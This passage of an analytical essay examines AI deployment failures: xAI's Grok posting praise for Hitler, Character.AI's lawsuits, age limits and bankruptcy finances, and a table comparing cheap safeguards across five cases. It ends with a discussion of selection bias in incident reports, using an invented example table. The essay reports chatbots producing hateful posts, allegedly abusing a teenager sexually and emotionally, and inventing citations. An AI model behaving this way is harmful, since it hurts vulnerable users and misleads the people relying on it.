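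xAI had the means to do both. Whether it wanted a strict filter is less clear, because Musk had set out to make Grok less "politically correct". A filter that blocked every impolite answer would have defeated that aim. But a company can allow rude jokes about politicians and still forbid praise for Hitler, so the product's purpose does not explain the missing check.

The commercial damage is hard to find. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, offered to resign after the incident, but the timing alone does not show why. On July 14, two days after the apology, the US Department of Defense announced contracts with xAI and three rivals, each worth up to $200 million. It had presumably chosen the companies earlier, but xAI did not lose its contract over the public, hateful posts. Much of the harm fell on the people the posts attacked, many of whom were not xAI's customers.

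### Character.AI: lawsuits, age limits and bankruptcy

Character.AI is the only one of the five companies that went bankrupt. Its app lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, and many users formed close attachments to them. According to Futurism, the company marketed the app as safe for children aged 13 and over. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company's founders thought users should decide what the service was for.

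In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him. Several other families also sued. The company settled the families' cases in 2026 for undisclosed sums, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. In January of that year, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

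Character.AI announced its main new safeguard on October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia's lawsuit. It would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations by November 25 and limit their chat time until then (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025)). Child safety advocates welcomed this, but others doubted that the company could reliably identify minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported.

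404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes a revolt by users over frustrating guardrails, advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models. Users complained about these together, so their complaints do not show how many people left because of the guardrails.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The court filings support a more complicated explanation for the collapse than a launch without safeguards.

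*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports more figures from the same declaration. The averages below are eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026, the highest it reached | 5.3 |
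| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Computing alone cost Character.ai more than it earned in its best month. Even without legal, marketing and rent expenses, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month at these rates. Its computing costs had been even higher earlier, at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. The company concedes in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

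Many AI companies lose money for years, though, and survive because investors keep funding them. Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. The $150 million it raised in 2023 would have covered nearly 18 months of losses at $8.5 million a month. So the lack of safeguards may have contributed to the company's failure by cutting off its funding, even though legal bills did not cause the losses. Investors also had an ordinary reason to stay away, since each conversation cost money and users paid little for it.

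The age limit does not seem to have removed most of the app's commercial value, since total revenue peaked nine months later. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025, before the limit, to $2.5 million in August 2026. Monthly subscription revenue reached $2.8 million in August 2026, up from $0.6 million in January 2024. Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, and some of the advertising growth may reflect how new that business was.

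In December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals, and hearings are set for December 7 and 8.

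Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, so the winning bid is about 3% of its former value. Safeguards cannot account for the whole fall. In 2024, before the first lawsuit over a death, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back to Google. After losing its founders, the company stopped building its own large models and adapted open ones instead, which made it less distinctive. A buyer at a bankruptcy auction can also bid low for a business that loses millions of dollars every month.

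The sale created another dispute over safeguards. Dupré reports that the platform has about 21 million accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' information. Character.AI replies that the buyer will keep running the service and will not receive accounts or data from users under 18. Adult users' chat histories, however, will go to a company those users did not choose. Deleting old conversations, or letting users decide whether to transfer them, would reduce that risk at little cost.

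### Who paid, and what a cheap safeguard could have done

The five failures differ greatly in scale, and the amount a company paid does not measure the harm to anyone else. The last column of this table is a judgement about each case, not a test result.

| Case | Who bore the loss | Cheap safeguard | Would it have prevented the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Samsung, and staff who lost a useful tool | Clear data rules and scans of uploads | Partly, since a scan could miss measurements |
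| Deloitte Australia | The government, with a refund of about 22% | Opening every cited source | Very probably |
| Air Canada | One passenger for 15 months, then the airline | Comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy | Probably, if the answers were stored text |
| xAI | People whom the posts attacked, and to a lesser extent xAI | Tests before the update and an alarm on hateful posts | Probably most of it |
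| Character.AI | Children and families, then the company and its creditors | Barring minors from open-ended chats at launch | Uncertain, since children can lie about their age |

In hindsight, these safeguards look easier than they were. After the ruling, everybody knew which sentence on Air Canada's website was wrong, and correcting it would have taken minutes. Before the ruling, staff would have had to check every answer the chatbot could give. The figures of 33 hours for the airline and 12.5 hours for Deloitte allow for this and are still small for companies of that size.

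The effect of a safeguard is least certain for Character.AI, where the alleged harm was by far the worst. Asking users their age might have kept out some younger children, but any 14-year-old could have got in by typing a false birth date. A stricter check would have kept out more children, but it would also have turned away some adults and required users to provide more personal data. Barring minors from the start would have reduced the company's user numbers while it was trying to impress investors with its growth.

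In the other cases, the safeguards probably existed, but nobody had enough reason to use them. Deloitte could check a reference, Air Canada could read its own policy, and xAI could test an update. Outsiders did much of the checking instead. A passenger kept a screenshot, an academic looked up the sources, and xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find faults. A company that relies on the public to find its mistakes saves the cost of monitoring, but some people find those mistakes by being harmed by them.

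Only Samsung clearly stopped using ChatGPT because of a failure, and it was planning a replacement at the time. Grok returned, Deloitte's corrected report stayed on the department's website, and Character.AI kept running for two years after the first lawsuit over a death. In these cases, missing safeguards seldom led companies to abandon the technology and mostly led to losses from its continued use, often borne by others.

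### The cases that nobody publishes

These five cases cannot show how common such failures are. Each became public because someone had a reason and a way to publicise it. Moffatt wanted a refund, Rudge knew the literature, Grok's posts were public, families went to court, and a journalist obtained Samsung's memo. If a consultant's report cites an imaginary article and no reader looks it up, the error goes unrecorded. Other cases stay hidden because they are settled privately or because the company quietly corrects a wrong answer after the first complaint.

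Successful deployments are missing too. An airline chatbot that states the refund policy correctly for a year leads to no ruling and little news coverage. The companies that sold and installed it may publish a success story, but they choose which customers and figures to include. An outside evaluation would be more useful, but newspapers have less reason to commission one than to report that a chatbot praised Hitler.

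These gaps carry over into collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, lists Bloomberg's story about Samsung as a numbered report. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) describes the same 2023 leak, but the entry is dated June 27, 2026, and the site labels its summary as AI-generated. Counting entries by date would therefore add a new leak in 2026, and merging the two collections without removing duplicates would count one event twice.

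A good safeguard can look almost useless when its successes go unreported. In this invented example, testing before launch cuts the rate of serious failure from 5% to 1%, and one failure in ten reaches the press.

| | Tested before launch | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious failures | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Failures in the press | 8 | 10 | 18 |

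Testing had cut the failure rate by four-fifths, but discovering this would require counting the 162 unpublished failures and the 9,820 deployments that had no serious failure, as well as the published cases. A reader of the press would find only 18 failures, eight of them at companies that had tested their systems, and might conclude that testing hardly matters.

The press may also report failures at some companies more often than at others. A mistake by Deloitte makes a better story than the same mistake by a firm with three employees, and Deloitte probably has more written rules. If journalists reported 20% of failures at companies that test and 5% at those that do not, the table would show 16 published failures among the tested deployments and five among the others, and testing would appear to cause failures.

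A single case can still disprove a general claim, however rare the fault is. Deloitte's report shows that an approved and securely hosted model can produce false references that a consultancy's review fails to catch. The ruling against Air Canada shows that a company may be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if the chatbot links to the right one.
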